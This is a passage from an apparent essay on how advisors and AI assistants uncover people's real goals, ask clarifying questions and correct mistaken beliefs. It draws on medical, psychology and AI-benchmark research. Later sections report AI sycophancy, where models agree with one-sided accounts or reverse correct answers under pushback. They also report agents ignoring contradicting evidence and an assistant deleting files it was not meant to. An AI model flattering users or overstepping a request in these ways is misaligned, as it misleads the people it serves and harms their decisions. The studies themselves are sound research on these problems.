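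### "Something else" and "anything else"

The best-known experiment on wording is by Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*. It involved 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 of their patients. Before the visit, patients listed the concerns they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctor to ask one of two questions after each later patient had described their main problem:

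- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"

English speakers tend to use "any" in negative statements ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones, so the researchers expected "anything" to encourage patients to say no. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53% said yes to "anything else" and 90% said yes to "something else". Compared with usual visits, asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while asking about "anything else" had no detectable effect. Neither question made visits longer.

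A later British study did not find the same effect. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, randomly assigned 21 GPs to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns", or to consult as usual, and recorded 320 patients. Patients discussed a very similar number of concerns in all three groups.

This is weak evidence against the American result, because only 9 of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, so a better question could have helped few of them. In the American trial, more than a third of the patients with several concerns left with at least one unmet when the doctor asked no extra question. In the British consultations without the new questions, about half of the patients brought up a further issue or mentioned a list without being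 asked. The British wording, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", is also less natural than the American version. Still, relying on a single word is risky when the main evidence for it comes from 20 doctors.

Leydon and colleagues suggest the timing of the question may matter more than the wording. Their trial did not test timing separately, since both new questions came early in the visit, but other evidence suggests late questions work badly. In American recordings that Barnes and Woods describe, doctors often asked "Any other concerns?" at the end of the visit while typing or standing up. Stuart (2018) cites research showing that patients take such questions as a sign that the appointment is over. An assistant that ends a long answer with "Is there anything else I can help with?" may give the same impression.

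People also have to work out what a question covers. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 recorded visits and found that questions about further concerns steered patients away from conditions that a doctor had already diagnosed. B could similarly misjudge what is relevant. If asked "Is there something else you'd like to know about the loan?", B might not mention the pay cut, because it is not a fact about the loan. Asking "Is something else changing in your finances this year?" makes clear that the pay cut counts.

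### Choosing the form of a question

An early paper on advisory programs, Wu and Horster's *Active Acquisition for User Modeling in Dialog Systems*, shows how open and closed questions can work together. In its example, a visitor to San Francisco asks how to get to the centre of the bay. A program that guessed might suggest driving to Treasure Island, then hiring a yacht, and the visitor would have to object that the first is on land and the second costs too much. A program that listed every option would include windsurfing and swimming in a wetsuit. Wu and Horster's preferred program starts with an open question, why the visitor wants to go there. The visitor wants to photograph the skyline, so the program then asks a closed question, whether Treasure Island would do or a cruise is necessary.

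The program asks the open question first because it has no information yet about which options matter. Once it has that information, a closed question settles the choice with less effort. If the closed question had come first, the program would have had to guess which options to include.

A specific question can also make it easier to raise something awkward. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form that British patients filled in before seeing a GP. Because the form asked directly, some patients found it easier to raise low mood or worries about their health. One woman with lupus suspected that the pain in her side came from her liver, but hesitated to say so in case she seemed to be telling the doctor how to do their job. If B is embarrassed about losing a job, B may be more likely to mention it when asked "Has your income changed,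 or is it about to?" than when asked a general question about goals.

An advisor with several questions can usually ask the most useful one first, since the answer may show whether the others matter. For example, the planned date of a house purchase matters only if the person mentions a mortgage. Sending four questions together makes people read some that don't apply to them, though it saves time if replies take days. Some medical guidance tells clinicians to keep asking patients for further concerns until they have none left. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, a plan for a systematic review of this research, rejects that as impractical in a short visit.

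It also helps to ask what the person has already tried. B might reply, "I asked the lender to defer a payment, but they said I'd have to miss one first." This reveals B's goal and an obstacle to the advice the advisor was about to give. C might say that a mortgage broker recommended clearing the loan. The advisor would then know where C's belief came from and could ask what figures the broker used.

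Sometimes the advisor already has a strong guess and only wants to check it. Restating the guess is quick, but a question like "You won't need the €6,000, will you?" makes it awkward to disagree. The advisor could say instead, "I've assumed you can manage without the €6,000 for the next year. What might you need it for?" The person can then correct the assumption by answering the question, without having to contradict the advisor. Timing also matters, since Singh Ospina and colleagues found that doctors sometimes cut patients off by restating what the patients had just said.

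The last option is to show the person a draft. For the car loan, the draft could be one line: "After the payment you'd have no savings, owe €6,000, and still pay €365 next month." A would probably accept this. B would object to the €365, and C might object to having no savings. The draft therefore distinguishes the hypotheses as well as a question does, and it exposes B's false belief even if the advisor never suspected it.

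### Questions written by language models

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early comparison of several of these forms, using the GPT-4 of the time. They wanted to know how well the model could learn the preferences of 388 people about which articles to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some people for up to five minutes in one of three ways:

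- It invented examples for them to judge, such as an unusual email address.
- It asked yes-or-no questions.
- It asked open questions.

Other people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed of learning also counted toward the score. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the experiment was too small to confirm the difference on the bread topic. People also generally found answering them less demanding than writing a paragraph. The yes-or-no results suggest that good questions don't have to be open, at least when the advisor already knows what kind of preference to ask about.

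When GPT-4 predicted which email addresses a person would accept, it did slightly worse with the person's written description of their preferences than with no information about them. This may have been chance, but some people had described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, which they had not thought of until they saw it. This is a good reason to show people examples and drafts.

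Li and colleagues studied preferences, not false beliefs like B's. They also left the choice of questions to GPT-4's judgement and suggested that later systems measure uncertainty explicitly, as REVOIR does. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, take a different approach that is close to the definition of a test given above. Their system keeps several hypotheses about what kind of support a user needs. For each thing it might say next, it works as follows:

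1. A language model writes replies that a user might give under each hypothesis.
2. The system converts the replies into vectors, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning, and averages them to get one vector, *e*ᵢ, per hypothesis.
3. It calculates how much the vectors differ:

S = 1 − (1/*M*) × Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, μ)

Here *M* is the number of hypotheses, μ is the average of their vectors, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. S is 0 if every hypothesis predicts the same reply, and "So you want to save on interest?" would score close to 0. The system can score statements as well as questions, because a sympathetic remark may also draw different replies from people with different needs. When talking to users, the system adds S to a score for how well each candidate fits advice saved from earlier conversations, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

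The system did better than the alternatives on three tests, but the users were simulated. Like expected information gain, the score counts differences that would not change how the system should help.

*PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling system that chooses questions by looking for gaps in its notes on a user's problem. The notes fall under six headings, including what triggered the problem, what keeps it going and how it affects daily life. The system scores each heading for whether its notes are missing, poorly supported or out of date, then writes questions to fill the biggest gaps. It is cautious about asking what helps the user cope, because this could turn the conversation to solutions too soon. In a study with 27 people in Korea, the system asked questions about as often as professional counsellors do, and a counsellor judged that it understood people's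 core problems better than simpler versions did.

Filling gaps is a good way to discover things nobody had thought to ask about, but it does not test a guess. An advisor could complete the form with B's balance, interest rate, savings and repayment date and still mistake B for A.

### Treating answers as evidence

A person's answer is evidence about what they want, but it can mislead, partly because people forget some of their goals. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney tested this in *Generating Objectives* (2008). They asked participants to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision, such as choosing an internship, and then to mark which objectives on a longer list were relevant to them. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they rated the missing ones about as important as those they had thought of themselves.

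So when C says the aim is to get a mortgage, the advisor should not conclude that this is C's only aim, since C may also care about having money for emergencies. However, the experiment cannot fully separate objectives people had forgotten from ones they adopted because they saw them on a list, since few people would say that "financial security" didn't matter to them.

According to research on constructed preferences, which addresses that second possibility, people often work out what they want while answering, instead of recalling a preference they already have. In a classic 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar value, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. People with a settled preference should have favored the same bet whether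 they were choosing or pricing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried to eliminate the effect in 1979, but it persisted.

Wording can also influence reports of plain facts. In a 1975 paper on leading questions, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus described asking some people "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" and others the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently". The first group reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week and the second 0.7.

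A leading question also makes the answer less informative. Suppose the advisor asks, "You're hoping your monthly payment will fall, aren't you?" B would almost certainly say yes (0.95), but so would half of the people like A and C. A yes raises the probability of B only to 0.32, compared with 0.64 after the neutral question, "Do you expect your monthly payment to go down?" An advisor who treats the two answers as equally strong evidence will be far too confident after the leading question. Repeating the question will not help much, because someone who agreed out of politeness will probably agree again. The advisor would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the person's reaction to the draft.

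People can also understate what they want. Barnes and Woods report that patients rarely ask outright for the treatment they hope to get. Patients also tend to play down their own ideas about what is wrong, often by mentioning a serious illness and adding that it is unlikely. An advisor who takes such a remark literally may drop the subject the person wanted to discuss.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences by comparing the final judgements of people it had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They saw no difference. This is reassuring, but the two groups contained different people, so the comparison would miss opposite changes that cancelled out. Writing a paragraph may also change preferences.

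An advisor cannot avoid influencing people entirely. Reminding someone of a goal they have forgotten is a useful service, but it is also a suggestion. The order of the conversation can at least keep the two apart:

1. Ask what prompted the request before mentioning interest, instalments or mortgages.
2. Ask what else matters to the person in this decision, and give them time to make their own list.
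3. Only then mention things they have left out. Include reasons to keep the money as well as reasons to repay, and ask which of them matter.
4. Describe the result of each option in the same terms, such as savings left, monthly payment and total interest, and ask for a reaction.

The advisor can then tell what the person brought up from what they merely agreed with, and can put more weight on the first.

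This would be excessive for A, who knows what they want and would say so at step 1. It matters more for C, who may not have decided when to buy. If C says clearing the loan matters most, but then chooses the larger deposit after seeing the figures, the advisor has no good reason to treat either answer as the true preference. C needs to know that the two answers conflict, and may need time to think before moving any money.

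## Turning what has been learned into advice or action

What the advisor has found out about the person's goal and beliefs determines what to say next.

| What the advisor has found | What to do | In the car-loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The request depends on a false belief | Correct the belief before answering | Tell B first that the instalment will stay at €365 |
| The goal is clear but the plan serves it badly | Offer a better plan | Suggest that B ask the lender for a longer term |
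| The person understands the choice, but the advisor dislikes it | State the concern once, then help | Tell someone who hates owing money that they will have nothing for emergencies, then explain how to pay |
| Nobody can settle an important doubt yet | Name the doubt and what would settle it | Tell C that only a mortgage lender can say whether the debt or the deposit matters more |

Person A has no false belief and a good plan, so the advisor can simply explain how to repay.

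The correction has to come first because B may stop reading once the instructions seem complete. A reply to B could begin: "Repaying €6,000 won't lower your monthly payment of €365, but the loan will end sooner. To pay less each month, you could ask the lender to spread the €12,000 over five years. The instalment would then be about €232, but you would pay about €780 more in interest." The reply mentions the extra interest because B might then prefer to leave the loan alone and use the savings to cover the instalments.

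Correcting a belief doesn't always change the decision. Person D wants to save interest but also expects a lower instalment. D would probably still repay after the correction, so D needs the correction and then the same instructions as A.

The advisor can give C useful advice without settling the doubt. Waiting a month for a mortgage lender's figures adds about €30 in interest on the €6,000, but once C pays the money, C may be unable to get it back.

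### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic released its current approach for Claude in January 2026. It uses the document in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The document's main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things for Claude to consider:

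- **Immediate desires** are what the person is asking for, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
- **Final goals** are the reasons behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, but need not fix them.
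- **Background desiderata** are standards that the person might not mention even when describing their goals, such as staying in the same programming language.
- **Autonomy** is the person's right to decide about their own life and work. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
- **Wellbeing** includes the person's long-term interests. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress.

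B's immediate desire is to make a repayment, and the final goal is a payment they can afford. B probably also wants to avoid missing an instalment, though B might not think to say so. The savings are B's to spend, but spending them just before a pay cut could harm B's wellbeing. Askell and Carlsmith give no formula for weighing these considerations, but they tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also warn against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants and against asking needless questions during simple tasks.

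OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants its models to give a safe guess or an answer that works under several interpretations, state their assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. To avoid trivial questions, the models should assume that the user has roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person. They may politely object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision.

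The two companies would probably want much the same reply to the car-loan message. They differ more in how they limit an assistant's initiative. OpenAI prohibits its models from acting on goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. If a user describes trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague unasked. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they set a similar limit in their example of an assistant that reports extra bugs without necessarily fixing them. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described.

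### Serving a goal without taking over the decision

An advisor who looks past the request risks replacing the person's judgement with their own. People usually know more about their lives than an advisor can infer from a few messages, which is one reason to take their requests literally. Another is that literal answers are predictable. If someone asks how to repay a loan and receives a lecture on emergency funds, they may not know which guess about them led to the lecture, so they can't easily correct that guess. An AI assistant can also apply the same idea of a sensible life to millions of people, including many who don't share it.

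But a literal answer also depends on a guess. An advisor who gives B only the payment instructions assumes that B understands the loan, and leaving B with a false belief hardly respects B's wishes.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the advisor corrects beliefs and leaves the person's goals alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn them and not stop them, because only they can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. An advisor in a conversation nearly always has time to warn the person. Telling B about the instalment helps B get what B wants, and B can still decide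 to pay.

The distinction is harder to apply when the advisor cannot tell a preference from a mistake, as with someone who spends their last savings to clear a debt. Askell and Carlsmith address the related problem of how far people should rely on Claude, and suggest asking whether the person would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. An advisor could apply the same test to advice, but can easily imagine that the person would agree with it. It is safer to describe the consequences and let the person reflect on them.

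Even then, the advisor influences the decision by choosing which consequences to mention. An advisor who mentions only the interest saved on the car loan steers the person towards repayment, even if every word is true.

### When the assistant acts for the person

A wrong guess does more harm when an assistant edits files or spends money, because later steps may depend on the guess and the person may not see the mistake until the work is finished. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

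Under OpenAI's approach, the user and the assistant agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip from San Francisco to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, three hotel nights, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can then approve many steps with one confirmation. If the assistant later finds an option outside the agreed scope that seems better for the user, it must ask before taking it.

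OpenAI also warns against asking for approval too often, since people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically. The assistant can avoid this by matching the check to the harm a mistake would do:

- **Act without asking** when a step is within the agreed task and changes little or nothing. For the car loan, the assistant could read the contract and calculate the remaining interest.
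- **Keep the step reversible** when the assistant can do so cheaply. In OpenAI's example of clearing out an inbox, the assistant offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.
- **Show a preview** when the person could spot a mistake more easily than describe their wishes in advance. The same assistant offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them.
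- **Ask for confirmation** before any step that would be hard to undo, and describe its result as well as the step itself.

A good request for confirmation would include the savings B would have left and the next instalment, to give B a chance to notice the problem. If the request were only "Transfer €6,000 to the lender?", B would say yes without noticing it.

### What coding agents do with incomplete instructions

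Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, are useful for studying how AI acts on a user's behalf because researchers can test whether the finished program does what the user needed.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten 500 reports of real software problems, removing important details. A simulated user had the full reports and could answer questions, but the agents trying to fix the problems almost never asked unless told to. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, partly because it read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. It got almost as much information from an average of four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

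Newer models still had trouble recognising when to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators put three to five obstacles, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Given all the missing information, the models completed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they completed only 4–24%. These figures exaggerate the everyday problem, because the researchers chose obstacles that the models could not get past by guessing, and the models had to resolve every obstacle in a task to pass.

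Many of the gaps became clear only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

However, some questions quickly lose their value if an agent waits to ask them. Gulati and colleagues gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at different points. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tasks, when either the goal or the data source was unclear.

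| When the agent got the missing information | Goal unclear | Data source unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal late was no better than never learning it, probably because the agent had already built the wrong thing. Each column covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a separate test, three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent would do better to look around briefly, settle the goal before building anything, and ask about details as they come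 up.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents could question a simulated client for as long as they liked, but only before they started building. Of nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67% of its programs passing every test. The researchers measured the effect of asking on two of the lower-scoring models:

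| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | Given all the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Real clients would probably help less, since the simulated one knew every requirement and a second model checked its replies for accuracy. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents later gave wrong answers about it in 3–6% of cases, depending on the model.

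Agents can also lose track of what they have learned. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way. The strongest models succeeded about half as often as they did when given the same tasks in full. Some agents forgot earlier requirements or broke working code as the feedback accumulated.

In all these studies, someone could supply the missing information if the agent asked. B's case is different because B does not know that the instalment will stay the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks around this problem. In their main example, the owner of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation is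 missing, so retrying would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent can find out by reading the records.

The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received partial instructions instead of complete ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. On the first attempt, the share of requirements the agents met was 16 to 34 percentage points higher when they were told to treat the instructions as evidence of what the user needed than when told to follow them literally. Making them write a plan first did not raise their success rates.

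The agent sometimes found evidence but didn't use it. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, the agent ran a check that displayed the fault but never fixed it. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it, as an assistant would if it read the loan contract and then made B's payment anyway.

The tasks were harder than typical requests, since the first instructions never covered more than two of the five requirements. But Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of first instructions left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. The rest would presumably have had to come from the user. In the car loan example, an adviser could read in the contract what happens to the instalment, but would have to learn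 about the pay cut from B.

### When the advisor hears only one side

People also ask for advice about conflicts with a partner, relative or colleague. The advisor hears only one person's account and usually has no contract to check. Simply accepting that account risks sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising someone more than the facts warrant.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. A language model classified about 38,000 of these (6%) as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

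The researchers then used a classifier to look for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. They found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

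Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when it has heard only one side. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because people may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already likely to flatter them. The classifier also looked for giving way under challenge, which can happen only when a user pushes back.

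Anthropic created training scenarios for its next models from common forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and less often in other areas too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

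The study covers only Claude users, and its automated grader may misjudge conversations, although the researchers checked a small number by hand. Other changes between models may explain some of the improvement. The transcripts also do not show what people did afterwards.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how such answers affect people. They compared 11 language models with human advisers on general advice requests and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than people did, according to the figures published in *Science* in 2026 and reported in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 forum posts, but in the 2025 version of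 the paper, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

The rate is much higher than Anthropic's 9%, but the two are not directly comparable because Cheng and colleagues chose posts in which agreement was probably a mistake, while Anthropic looked at everything users asked. The Reddit readers, like the models, had heard only the writer's side, yet they still found fault with the writer. This suggests that a one-sided account often contains enough information to see the other person's point of view.

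In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI model. The researchers had set up one version to endorse people's actions and another not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Across the published experiments, which had more than 2,400 participants, people judged the two kinds of model equally objective.

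The experiment measured people's intentions, not their actions, and some participants may have been in the right. Still, the results suggest that user satisfaction is poor evidence of good advice. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect. An advisor can address this by asking what the other person would say about the argument, and by making any judgement conditional, as in "If she knew you were relying on her, it was unfair of her to cancel."

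### Telling new evidence from insistence

When a person disagrees with advice, the advisor has to decide whether the disagreement is new information or only pressure. As with answers to questions, this depends on whether the person would have said the same thing even if the advice were right.

Suppose B responds to the correction with "No, the payment will definitely go down." B would say this whatever the contract contains, because B believes it, so the advisor learns about B's belief but nothing new about the loan. If B sends an amended contract, the advisor can check the claim against it.

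An advisor learns more about what a person wants when the person insists on a plan after hearing its drawbacks. Suppose the advisor explains that repaying would use up the savings and leave the instalment unchanged, and the person replies, "I know. I want to do it anyway." Before the reply, the advisor thought two explanations were equally likely: the person mainly wanted to owe less, or they still expected a lower instalment. If the reply has a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the probability that they mainly want to owe less rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

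Hearing the person repeat a statement adds little evidence, because someone who has said it once will probably say it again if asked, whichever explanation is true. If the probability of a repeat is 0.95 under the explanation the advisor favors and 0.9 under the other, the advisor's estimate that the favored explanation is true rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. The advisor should keep the facts as they are, accept the person's decision and help with the payment.

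In a personal conflict, a more detailed account is not necessarily stronger evidence. Someone who has lived with a partner for ten years could probably list ten selfish things the partner has done, whether or not the partner is generally selfish. If they chose the examples to support their case, the length of the list mostly reflects the time they spent on it. A specific observation can be more informative than a general complaint. A considerate partner is much less likely to prompt the statement "He has taken my bank card and won't give it back" than "He's so controlling", which people also say about minor disagreements. The advisor has still heard only one side, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify discussing the person's safety and access to money before being sure the account is accurate.

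An advisor can also be too stubborn. If the radio host in Kass's transcripts had dismissed a caller's health worries as mere resistance, he would have missed her reason for keeping so much in savings. Before changing or repeating an assessment, an advisor can ask two questions:

1. Does the message contain anything I didn't already know?
2. Would the person be less likely to say it if my assessment were right?

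If both answers are yes, the advisor should reconsider and explain what made the difference, so the person can correct any misunderstanding. If B says, "My last lender lowered the payment," the false belief probably came from that earlier loan, and the advisor can explain that this contract works differently.

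## Training assistants to ask before they advise

AI assistants often answer a vague request immediately when asking a clarifying question first would help the person more. Researchers have measured how often this happens and have tried several ways to train assistants to ask first.

### How rarely assistants ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-3.5's messages with those of people who gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charitable donation in 300 conversations. GPT-3.5 generated a replacement for each of their messages from the preceding conversation. In one lesson, a student mentions leading the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher checks the meaning by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead generated a reply that being a class leader was a big responsibility.

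In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked for more detail in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. The supporters asked what the other person meant in 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked for more detail about as often as teachers did, but it rarely asked what the student meant (0.6% of messages, compared with 3.8% for teachers).

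*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real use, reports that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. The humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who have different reasons to ask. In separate conversations where people played the assistant, they asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. The clearer difference is that models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

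The same study collected 1,740 opening messages from real users and tested models up to OpenAI's o3-mini on some of them. The models behaved correctly 96% of the time when no question was necessary, but only 2% of the time when one was. However, a program had decided which messages needed a question by predicting how the user would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. For example, it labeled "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though an assistant could reasonably just answer it.

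Baek and colleagues searched about 1.8 million opening messages in three public chat logs and found 16,447 requests for advice. One language model marked each requirement in a message and rated how specific it was, and the researchers used statistical clustering to sort the messages into six styles. The table compares three of these styles.

| | Typical request | Long, little information | Short and vague |
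|---|---|---|---|
| Reply gave a direct answer | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Options recommended | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Specificity of recommendations (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Reply asked for clarification | 6.7% | 8.1% | 11.9% |

The long, uninformative style made up 16% of advice requests in WildChat, the log with the most conversations, and 11% across all three logs. These users were much less likely to get an answer, but hardly more likely to be asked a question. People who were just as vague in a short message were asked questions more often, so models may fail to detect missing information when a message is long.

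The pattern held within every topic and at every message length, but it is only an association. The logs don't record what people wanted. Someone who writes a long, rambling message may want to think aloud, and a reply with no recommendation could suit them. To show that the style caused the difference, researchers would have to express the same need in both styles and compare the replies.

The logs also include old models. An earlier release of WildChat covers only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Figures for newer models come mainly from agents carrying out tasks, and they vary widely. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 asked in about half of the sessions where it lacked information, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The old rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant would question someone like B.

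### Why a question loses to a guess

Developers train assistants partly on comparisons, in which a rater (a person or another model) reads a conversation and picks the better of two replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess what the user wants instead of asking. The rater doesn't see how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question, so a complete answer that misreads the request can look better than a good question.

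In the car-loan example, explaining how to repay right after the first message was worth 4.4 points on average. The question "What do you hope will change once you have repaid it?" contains no advice, so a rater who sees only that question might give it 0. If the rater could also see the person's reply and the advice that followed, the question would be worth about 7.8, minus the time and patience it takes. A model trained on ratings of single messages learns to explain the repayment to everyone, including B.

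There is some direct evidence that training on preference comparisons makes models worse at judging when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons made by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these comparisons and saved ten versions along the way. The longer it trained, the less it agreed with human supporters about when to ask. An earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated example conversations, had no such effect. Models trained on comparisons made by people got worse in a similar way.

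But single-reply ratings cannot be the whole cause. In the emotional support conversations, Mistral asked for clarification in only 0.5% of messages before it was trained on comparisons and 0.9% afterwards, compared with 3% for humans, though its requests for more detail fell from 20% to 16%. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) suggest that models already lean towards carrying out instructions before anyone trains them to, because the text they learn from contains so many examples of it.

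### Rewarding questions for the answers they lead to

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask. When Shaikh and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5's requests for more detail rose from 11% of messages to 42%, far above the human rate, but the timing of the requests improved only slightly. REVOIR improves the timing without training, by estimating the value of each question during the conversation. Most other researchers have changed what they reward the model for.

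Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, reward questions that make a good final answer easier to write. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 invents a person, with a job, tastes and worries. It then writes an ideal answer to a request from that person, such as how to prepare for a job interview.
2. The model in training sees only the request. It asks up to three questions, and another model plays the person and replies. This happens ten times for each combination of person and request.
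3. The researchers calculate how probable the original model finds the ideal answer after each conversation, and keep the conversation with the highest probability.
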